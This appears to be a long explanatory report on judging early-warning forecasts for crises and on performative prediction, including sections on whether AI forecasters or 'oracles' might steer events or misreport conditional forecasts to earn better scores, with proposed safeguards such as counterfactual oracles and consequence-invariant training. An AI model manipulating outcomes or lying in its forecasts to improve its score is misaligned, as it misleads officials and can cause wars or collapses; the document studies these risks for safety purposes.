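| | Poor model, useless response | Good model, effective response | Poor model, harmful response |
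|---|---|---|---|
| Crises if nobody had responded | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Crises the response prevented | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Crises the response caused | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Crises observed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms | 12 | 4 | 16 |

In the second history, the analysts correctly estimated the risk of a crisis without a response. They gave each country an 80% chance, and 16 of the 20 would have had a crisis if no one had responded. Their average Brier score is still 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

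The ministry can observe only the fourth row of the table. Even with a longer list of alerts, it could not observe the first row, for the same reason that nobody can settle what the warnings about Macedonia and Kabul achieved.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A warning system can do harm even if its forecasts stay accurate once people use them, so that accuracy is a poor way to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from medicine. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it starts to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients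 who benefited most.

Suppose the two groups are the same size, and under the old policy 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survived six months. Under the new policy, survival among patients with fast tumours falls to 20%. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, making the model look better, because more of the patients it predicted would do badly now die within six months.

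A rise in a model's accuracy can be good or bad, depending on what people did before they had the model and what they do with it now. The results of van Amsterdam and colleagues translate to countries as follows.

| Before the forecasts | Response to the forecasts | If the forecasts then rank countries better | If they rank countries worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country got help | Help for high-risk countries | The response did harm | The response did good |
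| Every country got help | No more help for high-risk countries | The response did harm | The response did good |
| Every country got help | No more help for low-risk countries | The response did good | The response did harm |

For a prevention unit that sends mediators to the most endangered countries, a fall in its model's AUC is therefore a good sign. These rules hold only in a simple setting with two kinds of case and no other changes between the two periods. In real politics, a model's accuracy can also fall because the world has changed or because the model was poor to begin with.

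Calibration is also an unreliable test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in the same setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after people start using it only if its use made no difference to outcomes, either because nobody changed their decisions or because the changes had no effect. If a ministry reports that its forecasts were as well calibrated after their launch as before, the forecasts may not have changed any outcomes.

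### How past responses get into the training data

The response to one year's warnings also changes the data used to fit the next model. Liley, Emerson and colleagues give the example of influenza in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). A country vaccinates widely because of a risk assessment, and fewer people fall ill. Analysts who fit a new model to the later data may conclude that the risk is low and vaccination unnecessary.

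The same thing could happen with coups. Suppose 40% of countries whose soldiers have gone unpaid for three months suffer a coup attempt. Donors learn this from a model and start to cover the missing wages, which cuts the risk to 8%. Engineers then retrain the model on the years when donors paid. The new model predicts an 8% risk for countries with unpaid soldiers, so donors who trust it stop paying and the risk goes back to 40%.

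The 8% forecast was accurate for a country that was going to get the money, but donors wanted to know what would happen without it, which requires a counterfactual forecast. Liley and colleagues argue that even if repeated retraining settles on a stable forecast, the result is undesirable. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. A stable model might give 30%. Doctors would then treat the patient only partially, and the risk would stay at 30%. The forecast would be right, but the patient would get less treatment than a 50% risk justifies.

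Training the new model only on countries that received a warning but no help fails as a remedy if donors had reasons for choosing which countries to help. They may have skipped countries whose armies they knew were loyal, in which case the countries that got no help were safer than those that did.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a "holdout set" instead. A hospital picks some patients at random and treats them without calculating a score, as it did before the score existed. It then trains the next model on those patients alone. The paper's main example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Refitting that score to data from treated women could make it underestimate the risk to a dangerous degree.

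The method suits large populations. Under the paper's assumptions, the total loss from holding people out and from the remaining errors grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a thousand times as many patients means only about a hundred times the loss. But there are only about 190 countries, and a ministry can't hold many of them out.

### When data can reveal a forecast's effect

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when researchers can work out a forecast's effect from past data. In general, they cannot if the forecast follows mechanically from the facts about each case.

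Suppose a model always forecasts two percentage points of unrest risk for every 1% rise in food prices, and the actual risk goes up by three. Prices may cause all three points, or they may cause two while lenders frightened by the forecast add the third, at half a point for each point forecast. Both explanations fit the data, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them, because countries with the same rise in food prices always get the same forecast.

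Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which the two effects come apart:

- The forecasts contain some randomness, so that similar countries get different numbers.
- The forecasting formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the facts. If the model also uses the square of the price rise, and prices themselves raise the risk in a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecast.
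- The forecasts come in a few categories, such as "alert" and "no alert", while the underlying risk changes smoothly.

The second situation is a weak basis for policy, because nobody knows whether the risk of a coup rises linearly with food prices. The third gives reliable answers only near the boundary between categories, unless the facts and the forecast have separate effects that add together. All three also require that a forecast affects only the case it is about, which is doubtful for states, since money that leaves one country after a warning goes to another.

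Telling a successful warning from a false alarm requires a record of past forecasts. The job-training study by Rodemann and colleagues used a 2% sample of German labour records from 1975 to 2017, with more than 60 million rows and 28 facts about each person, but it could not measure how predictions of long-term unemployment had affected people. The researchers call their work an illustration because applying their method properly would require records of past predictions, which usually don't exist. They could count the people whose recorded details had changed, but they couldn't tell how many people's details would have changed without a prediction.

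### Ways to get a comparison

A ministry that wants to know whether its warnings work has four main options.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecasts | Forecasts no decision maker has read, and what then happened | A trusted keeper and no leaks |
| Random disclosure or timing | Countries whose alerts went out at once, and countries whose alerts a lottery held back | Permission to withhold or delay |
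| Alert threshold | Countries just above the threshold, and countries just below it | Many cases near the threshold, and scores nobody can nudge |
| Differences in access | Offices that receive the forecasts, and offices that don't | Access that has nothing to do with risk |

Analysts can test a model by depositing its forecasts, sealed, with an auditor who opens them after the deadline. Officials don't see the forecasts but may still act on what they read in the newspapers, so the test measures how well the model predicts events when officials act as they normally would. It cannot measure what effect the forecasts would have had if officials had read them.

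Combining sealed forecasts with a lottery tests both the model and the response. If the ministry in the first table had sent out ten of its 20 alerts at random and sealed the other ten, it could have expected four crises among the ten it sent out, whichever history was true. Among the sealed ten, it could have expected four if the response was useless, eight if it was effective and two if it was harmful. But ten countries in each group are far too few to distinguish these cases reliably. If alerts made no difference and 12 of the 20 countries had a crisis, chance alone would produce a gap of at least four crises between the groups about one time in six.

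Comparing cases just above and just below an alert threshold, like the provinces at 19% and 21% risk in the earlier example of arrests, needs no lottery. The comparison fails if analysts can move a country across the threshold, which they may want to do when their own scores depend on it. Repeated alerts cause another problem. Hospitals recalculate risk scores many times during a patient's stay, and researchers have sometimes classified patients by their highest score. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) points out that this score may date from after an earlier alert, when doctors had already changed the patient's care. A ministry that scores countries monthly could avoid this problem by limiting each month's comparison to countries with no previous alert.

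Changing the risk threshold for action can help distinguish successful warnings from false alarms. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a patient with a 12% risk who would be treated when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Researchers can then compare patients with the same risk before and after the change. For countries, this works only if little else changed at the same time and the ministry kept a record of its old thresholds.

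One way to tell is to compare offices that have the model with offices that don't, using a lottery to decide which ones get it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design for hospitals. Without a lottery, the officials who ask for forecasts are likely to be the ones who are already worried.

### The Wisconsin schools

American schools have used early warning systems for years to find pupils who may drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2014 trial covering 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils. The US Department of Education randomly gave such a system to about half of the schools. After a year, chronic absence was slightly less common in those schools than in the others. The trial found no effect on its other measures, such as suspensions and low grades.

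Wisconsin's system estimated each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled pupils "high risk" if that chance was below about 75.5%, and "moderate risk" if it was between about 75.5% and 81.5%. In Perdomo and colleagues' data on about 215,000 pupils, the system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of the high-risk ones.

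To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils within one percentage point of each boundary, in districts that used the system.

| Change of label | Pupils compared | Change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be a substantial effect for a label, but the data are also consistent with no effect. Only about 2% of the pupils were close enough to a boundary to be useful in either comparison.

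In the study, the system consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. For example, around 80% of white pupils with a score of about 35% graduated. Successful prevention would produce this pattern, but so would false alarms from a badly calibrated model. The high-risk label probably raised graduation rates by no more than 12 percentage points near the boundary, so it is unlikely to explain most of a 45-point gap unless help worked much better for pupils further below the boundary.

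According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without telling schools how to act on the scores or systematically collecting data on what they did. So if the labels had no effect, nobody can say whether the schools ignored them or tried things that failed.

An accurate warning may also add little to what people already know. Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have directed help just as well by looking only at pupils' schools and districts. Conflict forecasts have a similar problem. Mueller and Rauh found that almost 90% of outbreaks happen within two years of earlier violence in the same country, and officials know about that violence without a model.

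### How many alerts a test needs

Suppose a lottery decides which alerts go out, and alerts cut the risk of a crisis from 30% to 20%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding one that is (the power). The standard formula gives the number of alerts needed in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

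The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The test requires about 580 alerts across the two groups. If nobody responded to any of them, about 174 crises would follow.

Crises are too rare for such a test to be practical. Gleditsch reports 26 new civil wars between 2000 and 2009. At that rate, even a model that missed none would take 67 years to identify 174. The better of the two models he describes identified eight of the 26, so its test would take more than two centuries.

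Even this assumes that officials respond every time. If they act on only one alert in five, the average fall in risk shrinks from ten points to two, and each group needs about 8,100 alerts.

A looser definition of a crisis gives researchers more cases. Mueller and Rauh treat a single death in a month as conflict and count 2,112 outbreaks, but most of those are relapses into conflict. In countries with more than ten years of peace, the risk of an outbreak is about 0.2% a month. To detect the effect of a warning system that halved that risk, researchers would need about 47,000 country-months of data, or about 20 years from 190 such countries.

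It is much easier to test whether anyone reacts to alerts than whether alerts prevent wars. If alerts raise the share of countries that receive a mediator from 10% to 40%, about 30 alerts in each group are enough to detect the change. Researchers could study bond sales or arrests in the same way. Evidence of a reaction would not prove that a warning had prevented a war, but if alerts did not change what anyone did, the ministry could stop crediting them with preventing wars.

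### Is it right to withhold a warning?

A ministry that seals a warning to allow a comparison may have to watch a war it could have helped to prevent. Few ministers would want to explain that to a parliament, let alone to the country concerned. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge similar objections to randomising predictions about people. Lenders, for instance, can't set interest rates at random to see who defaults.

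Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to withhold forecasts from a holdout set. A holdout set confines the harm to the people in it, while a model trained on contaminated data gives everyone worse forecasts. This argument is persuasive for a hospital with thousands of patients but weaker for a ministry, because each country held out may contain millions of people and the ministry learns very little from it.

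A better argument for withholding some kinds of warning is that nobody knows whether they help. A public forecast of default may bring easier terms from creditors or start a run, and a forecast of protests may lead to concessions or arrests. Withholding such a forecast is not obviously worse than releasing it. This argument fails where a proven response is ready, such as peacekeepers after a civil war.

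Ministries can also choose designs that withhold less, such as sending every alert but using a lottery to decide whether it goes out today or in three weeks. A three-week delay is long enough to detect capital flight or a wave of arrests, but too short to judge mediation, which may take months.

Another approach is to hold a lottery only among countries with equal risks, when there isn't enough help for all of them. If ten countries have the same risk and the ministry has five mediation teams, five countries will go without however the teams are assigned. A lottery is at least as fair as choosing countries by how well connected their ambassadors are. However, it measures the effect of the mediators and not of the forecast, because the desk officers for all ten countries may have read the forecast.

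Issuing alerts for provinces instead of whole countries would provide many more cases and lower the stakes of each one. But neighbouring provinces affect each other. Suppose an alert brings in police from the province next door, so that the risk of riots falls by five percentage points in the province with the alert and rises by five in its neighbour. Comparing the two would make the alert appear to have reduced the risk by ten points, although the total danger had not changed. Researchers can reduce this error by assigning whole clusters of neighbouring provinces to the same group, but then they have fewer independent cases to compare.

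## Would a capable AI forecaster steer events to prove itself right?

Today's AI forecasters probably do not steer events, because developers have mostly trained them on questions that were already settled. That could change if companies train them on live forecasts that officials and investors act on. The people who control a trusted forecaster can also use it to steer events, however it was trained.

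AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an "oracle AI". Some have proposed building oracles because a system that cannot spend money or run programs seems safer than one that can. But an oracle can still influence events through the people who follow its answers. In the run on a state, one published number can determine whether lenders stay or leave. The worry is that an oracle might use this influence to make its forecasts come true. In the most extreme version, which Hudson cites, it might favour outcomes in which people die, because dead people are more predictable than living ones.

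### What makes steering likely

An AI forecaster can steer events only if people act on its forecasts. Steering is more likely if developers reward the system for its scores on events that its forecasts affected, and if the system can predict how people will react, but it could happen without either condition.

In the selection experiment by Krueger and colleagues, for example, programs could learn to steer without representing their own influence. Hudson points out that a model trained only on historical data might learn to aim for good scores in general. Once officials use it, it could pick forecasts that make good scores easier to get. A system that compares possible forecasts and chooses the one with the best expected score could do this from its first day in use.

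Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to steer "present" if steering would improve the system's performance, "revealed" if the system would learn to steer given enough ability and training, and "pursued" if the system does steer. A forecaster that does not steer today may have no such incentive, or may not yet be capable enough to act on it.

### Training on settled questions

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model on past events and hid all information from after each forecast date. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error halved. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also let their model search the web during training, with filters to remove later pages. They used more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

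Training on past events does not reward a model for misreporting, because its forecasts cannot change those events. But the historical data include the effects of other people's forecasts. A model trained on accounts of lenders withdrawing after downgrades can learn how lenders react to warnings. It then has some of the knowledge needed to steer events, although training has not rewarded it for using that knowledge.

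### Training on live forecasts

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on questions about events that had not happened yet. At 20:00 each day, the models received 500 questions about the next day, such as whether Dallas would reach a certain temperature. At 20:30 the next day, the program looked up the answers and adjusted the models according to their Brier scores. Forecasts generally improved over eight days of training.

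Han and colleagues do not report testing for steering. They probably would have found no steering, since there is no sign that anyone acted on the forecasts. If lenders to a finance ministry had been reading the forecasts, the test result would have depended on how the training method assigned credit for a good score.

Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish methods that hold the outcome fixed from methods that let it change with the forecast. Suppose a forecaster in the run on a state starts at 55%, which makes the true risk 53.8%. A method that holds the outcome fixed lowers the forecast because it is slightly too high. The risk then falls too, and both eventually reach 10%. A method that accounts for the forecast's effect keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 100%, which has the best expected score.

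| Training method | How it works | Forecast it reaches from 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated refitting | Fits the forecast to the latest outcomes | 10% |
| Gradient steps on each outcome | Moves the forecast a little towards what happened | 10% |
| Policy gradients | Makes forecasts that earned above-average scores more common | 100% |
| Q-learning | Estimates the average score of every forecast and picks the best | 100% |
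| Search over training settings | Keeps the settings that led to the best total score | 100% |

Refitting and gradient steps produce honest forecasts here, but they are not necessarily safe, because starting from 65% they would reach 90%. Neither the score nor anyone's welfare affects which of the two forecasts they reach.

Han and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which had each model make four forecasts for every question and compared their scores. All four were scored against the same outcome, so the comparison could reward a forecast for being closer to that outcome but not for changing it. If the four forecasts are close together, this should work much like gradient steps. Training that compares forecasts across different questions, each with its own outcome, could reward a forecast for changing the outcome.

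GRPO has a different problem. If an event has a 30% chance and all four forecasts are near 30%, training pushes the forecast down in the 70% of cases where the event does not happen. In the other 30% it pushes the forecast up, but more strongly, because the miss is larger. The pushes balance on average, since frequency times the size of the miss is 0.7 × 0.3 downward and 0.3 × 0.7 upward. But standard GRPO divides each push by the spread of the four scores, which makes all the pushes about equally strong. The downward pushes are more frequent, so the forecast drifts towards 0%.

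*AlphaBet* (2026) warns that using a proper scoring rule as the reward does not guarantee that training preserves the incentive to be honest. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on outcomes for a long time risk making forecasts close to 0% or 100%. Extreme forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model is steering events, though lenders would still react to them.

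### Regret and prediction markets

Some learning methods are designed to minimise "regret", the gap between the forecaster's score and the score of the best alternative forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues score the alternatives on the events that actually happened. They proved that, under mild conditions, average regret measured this way falls to zero only if the average forecast error does too. A forecaster that publishes 10% in the run on a state has no expected regret under this definition.

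Other researchers score each alternative forecast on the events it would have caused. The same 10% forecast then has an expected regret of 0.036, because announcing 100% would have given an expected score of 0.054 instead of 0.09. Minimising this kind of regret leads a forecaster to steer events.

Prediction markets discourage steering if every trader is small. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the market forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. Suppose each extra percentage point in the market forecast adds a quarter of a point to the risk. Under the Brier score, a trader with 1% of the capital then does best by misstating the risk by at most 0.125 points, compared with at most 12.5 points for a trader with all the capital. If a few rich traders dominate, the market forecast can be wrong even when the small traders' forecasts are accurate.

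### What experiments have found

The main experiments on hidden incentives to steer are from 2020 and used programs far simpler than today's language models. In one, Krueger and colleagues had a program repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised the immediate reward by half a point but lowered the reward at the next step by a full point. They trained the program to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected.

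With ordinary training, the program almost always ignored future rewards, as intended. But when the researchers trained many copies and replaced the worst with the best, the programs often learned to cooperate. Even without this selection, programs trained with Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. They usually repeated their last choice, so Q-learning credited cooperation with rewards that came from cooperating one step earlier. A developer therefore can't rule out steering just by setting the training method to ignore future rewards.

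They also simulated a news site whose recommender had to predict which articles users would click. By design, recommendations changed users' interests and drove some users away. Selecting among 20 recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner but also changed the users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a lack of steering by a weak forecaster is weak evidence that a stronger one wouldn't steer.

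Krueger and colleagues tried to stop this by moving the programs between copies of their environment, so that any change a program made would benefit another program instead. This mostly worked in the simple tests, but not on the news site.

Hudson simulated a decision maker who chose among eight actions using a model's forecasts of their results. He deliberately trained the model in a way that rewarded it for influencing the choice. Its forecasts became more accurate for the actions the decision maker chose, but less accurate across all eight actions. The decision maker's results stopped improving with this model, but kept improving with one that had no incentive to influence the choice. The simulation shows how steering can hurt the person relying on the forecasts, but not how often it would arise by accident.

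No one appears to have published a test of whether language models trained to forecast learn to steer events. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggested one in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Researchers would tell a model that they will do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would check whether the model favours simple experiments. They would then tell it that they will ignore its answers, and ask the same questions again.

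This test would be harder to interpret for political forecasts. An honest forecaster should also change its forecast when it learns that lenders will read it, because their reaction changes the risk. Researchers could use a simulated country whose response function they had set themselves. In the safer country with mild lenders, for example, an honest model would forecast 30% and a steering one would forecast 20%. The model would also have to behave as if the lenders were real.

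The current evidence that AI forecasters do not steer events comes from how developers train them and from the lack of any documented example. The training is good evidence about models that learned only from questions that were already settled. Few people have looked for examples, so the lack of them is weak evidence.

### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals. They intended it partly as a guardrail to check what AI agents are about to do. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). Their design limits goal-directedness and affordances but not intelligence.

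*The Case for Scientist AI*, from the nonprofit LawZero, explains the danger with the example of a footballer who makes a prediction while playing for Brazil in the World Cup and could help it come true on the pitch. In July, LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a formal safety argument by Bengio's team. The argument requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which a forecast's effects on the world can't influence which system the training produces. Each training run uses a fixed set of data, so training can't reward a forecast for changing future data. Developers also can't choose between versions by comparing their errors after release, which rules out the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied.

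This requirement does not determine which forecast to publish when several would be accurate. In the proposal, a separate program around the predictor can choose the safer one. In the run on a state, it would publish 10% rather than 90%. Someone has to define "safer", which is easy for a debt crisis but much harder for an uprising against a dictator.

If no forecast would stay accurate once published, the program can publish the one closest to the resulting risk. In the earlier example, neighbours send peacekeepers only if the forecast is at least 50%, and the peacekeepers cut the risk of war from 60% to 10%. The closest forecast is just under 50%, which would bring no peacekeepers and leave the risk at 60%. The most accurate forecast would therefore lead to a much higher risk of war than an exaggerated one.

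The safety argument also concerns whether training could accidentally produce an "inner optimiser", a system that pursues goals its training never rewarded. Even if fully trained predictors are honest, earlier versions produced during training might be dangerous. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. Commercial pressure is another difficulty, because companies like to keep whichever version of a product performs best for customers. They can't do this under consequence-invariant training if performance depends on the forecasts' own effects.

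### Steering by the forecaster's owner

Even if an AI forecaster is honest, its owner can publish a different number. Suppose an investment firm controls a forecaster that lenders trust, and each percentage point added to the published forecast raises a government's risk of default by a quarter of a point. The firm holds contracts that pay $100 million if the government defaults. If it overstates the risk by eight points, it raises the actual risk by two points and its expected payout by $2 million. A finance ministry that controlled the same forecaster could understate the risk and make default less likely, at least until lenders noticed.

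Politicians have often bet on themselves in prediction markets to make their chances look better, according to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). In that paper's model, manipulation can affect prices in both the short and the long run. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to study how a very rich trader with a biased view can distort prices. Neither result shows that a distorted price changes who wins an election.

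An AI that trades could affect prices even if nobody read its forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) turned a model's forecasts into hypothetical bets and found that the bets would have made money. Real bets would move the market price, which other people treat as a forecast.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much a firm could change a population by changing its predictions. A firm's performative power is

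P = the maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is the data about participant u under the firm's current predictor, z_f(u) is the data if the firm switched to predictor f, and "dist" is the distance between them. Suppose a company forecasts default risk for 100 countries. If the most influential change it could make to its predictor would move the risk by ten points in 20 countries and have no effect elsewhere, its performative power is two points.

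They proved that steering can reduce a firm's expected error by at most 4LP, compared with ordinary training on past data, where P is the firm's power and L measures how strongly the error depends on the data. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, L is 1, so a firm with a power of two points (0.02) could gain at most 0.08. The actual gain may be far smaller. In the safer country with mild lenders, the firm's power is 17.5 points and the limit is 0.70, but steering improves the score by only 0.005. The limit covers only gains in accuracy, not the profit an owner could make by betting on a default.

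### When many readers use one model

Competition can reduce performative power. Hardt and colleagues studied a market in which firms with equal influence each try to minimise their own prediction error. As the number of firms grows, their predictions approach a performatively stable point. If the firms collude, they have the same power as a monopoly and choose a performatively optimal point, which involves steering outcomes.

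Suppose a government borrows from two banks. Its risk of default is 30% plus a quarter of the forecast each bank reads. If both banks read an honest forecast of 60%, the risk is 60%. The table shows what happens if every forecaster instead publishes the number with the best expected Brier score.

| Who forecasts | Published forecast | True risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasters | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
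| A separate forecaster for each bank | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |
| One forecaster for both banks | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The shared forecaster gains more from exaggerating because it can move both banks at once, while a separate forecaster moves only one and is still penalized in full for its own error. With ten banks, ten forecasters and the same total influence, the best-scoring forecast would be about 61%, almost the honest figure.

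Sharing a model is also risky even when no forecaster is trying to steer events. Suppose each forecast is equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low. If both banks read the same forecast, the error always moves the risk of default by ten points, before any further reactions. If they read separate forecasts with independent errors, the errors cancel half the time.

Buying from two companies may not achieve this independence, because their products may run on the same language model or on models with similar training. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) studied simulated markets in which every trader was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Even with hundreds of traders, such a market can depend heavily on one model's mistakes. Hardt and colleagues also note that competing firms might collude because they have the same owners.

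A bank and a foreign ministry that use the same model may react in opposite ways, the bank by withdrawing loans and the ministry by sending aid. Their reactions could cancel out, leaving the model with little influence over the risk of default. But if the ministry normally sends aid only after its own analysts confirm a warning, the bank will probably act first.

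## How can governments get forecasts they can use?

Governments get more useful forecasts if they ask what would happen under each policy they are considering, rather than for a single number. They also need a way to keep the forecaster honest, a rule about who may read the forecast, and a record of what readers did with it. Researchers have worked out several remedies in theory, but most have been tried only in small simulations.

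### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecaster scored only on forecasts that nobody reads has no reason to influence events. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such an AI system a counterfactual oracle. It works in four steps.

1. Officials ask a question that a computer can check later, such as whether a government will miss a bond payment by December.
2. The system answers, and a lottery decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding it might be 5%.
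3. If the lottery hides the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic program waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the operators shut the system down with a score of zero, and only then do officials read the forecast.

A hidden forecast can't affect the outcome, so the system scores best by honestly reporting the risk it would expect if nobody read its answer. In the earlier example, a report of 60% or more brings aid that cuts the risk of war from 80% to 20%, so analysts scored best by reporting 59%. A counterfactual oracle would report 80%, and the aid would arrive. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future dangers want this kind of forecast, which can prompt action that keeps it from coming true.

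The drawback is that published forecasts will often look wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 if nobody had read the forecast therefore earned 7.8 when the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network was trained to predict what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast.

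Officials usually want to know the risk if nobody acts, but a counterfactual oracle forecasts the risk if nobody reads its forecast. In the earlier example of unpaid soldiers, donors who covered the wages cut the risk of a coup from 40% to 8%. If donors did so routinely, the oracle would forecast 8%, because they would pay even without a forecast. It would forecast the risk without payments only if donors stopped paying whenever the lottery hid its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

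Hiding forecasts would also do harm. If the lottery hid 5% of the warnings about 100 countries like the one in the aid example, five countries would get no aid, and about three more wars would follow. In return, the forecaster would get little feedback, since a ministry that asked about 190 countries once a year would score only nine or ten answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the system's own model of the world. Officials could then read every real forecast, but they would have to trust the system's model of what happens when nobody reads them.

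Hiding one system's forecast may not be enough when other systems are forecasting too. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if officials hide one system's answer, they must not put the same question to a second system, because the first would then forecast the effects of the second's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also lists interactions between oracles among the factors that determine their safety. Suppose ten ministries run separate lotteries and lenders panic at any warning. When one ministry's forecast is hidden, lenders can still read the other nine, so the hidden forecast scores best if it predicts the panic. A single lottery for all ten would solve this, but the ministries would have to agree to share it.

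Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers, which leaves it no room for persuasive arguments. This helps little against self-fulfilling forecasts. In the run on a state, an answer of "low risk" or "high risk" is enough to determine whether lenders stay. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the worst questions for such a system are those where giving an answer can turn that answer from unlikely to likely.

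### A separate forecast for each policy

A conditional forecast gives the risk under a named policy, such as "50% if we extend the loans, 90% if we suspend them". Officials can use it to compare the policies they are choosing between. If the forecast changes the ministry's decision, that change doesn't make the forecast wrong, because each probability already assumes a decision.

Choosing between policies by their forecasts gives the forecaster a new reason to lie. Suppose the true risk of collapse is 50% under policy A and 90% under policy B, and the ministry will choose the policy with the lower forecast.

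| Report | Forecast under A | Forecast under B | Ministry chooses | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 90% | A | 0.25 |
| Dishonest | 95% | 90% | B | 0.09 |

The lie improves the score because collapse under B is easier to predict. In 100 such countries, it would also cause 40 more collapses. The ministry could not detect the lie from the outcomes, because it would never have tried policy A. As Hudson explains, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such lies if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best.

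The problem is smaller for rare events. If the risk is below 50% under every policy, the safest policy is also the most predictable, so a forecaster judged by the Brier score and a ministry that wants the lowest risk prefer the same policy. They can still disagree when policies differ in cost. Suppose a mediation mission would cut the risk from 20% to 15%, but the ministry will pay for it only if it cuts the risk by at least ten percentage points. If the forecaster reports honestly, the ministry won't fund the mission, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.16. If the forecaster claims that the risk without a mission is 30%, the ministry will fund it, and the expected score improves to about 0.13.

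Prediction markets have a similar weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed running one market for each possible decision and cancelling all bets on the options not chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two fifths for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert gets paid for correcting the solar forecast.

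Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead if it doesn't separate a policy's effect from the traits of the countries that usually get the policy. For example, a model trained on historical data might forecast more war with peacekeepers than without them, because peacekeepers are usually sent where the risk of war is already high. Officials should ask forecasters how they separated the policy's effect from that existing risk.

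### Leaving some decisions to chance

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can guarantee honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker then divides each score by the probability it had given to choosing the option it took. The researchers compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked count for more.

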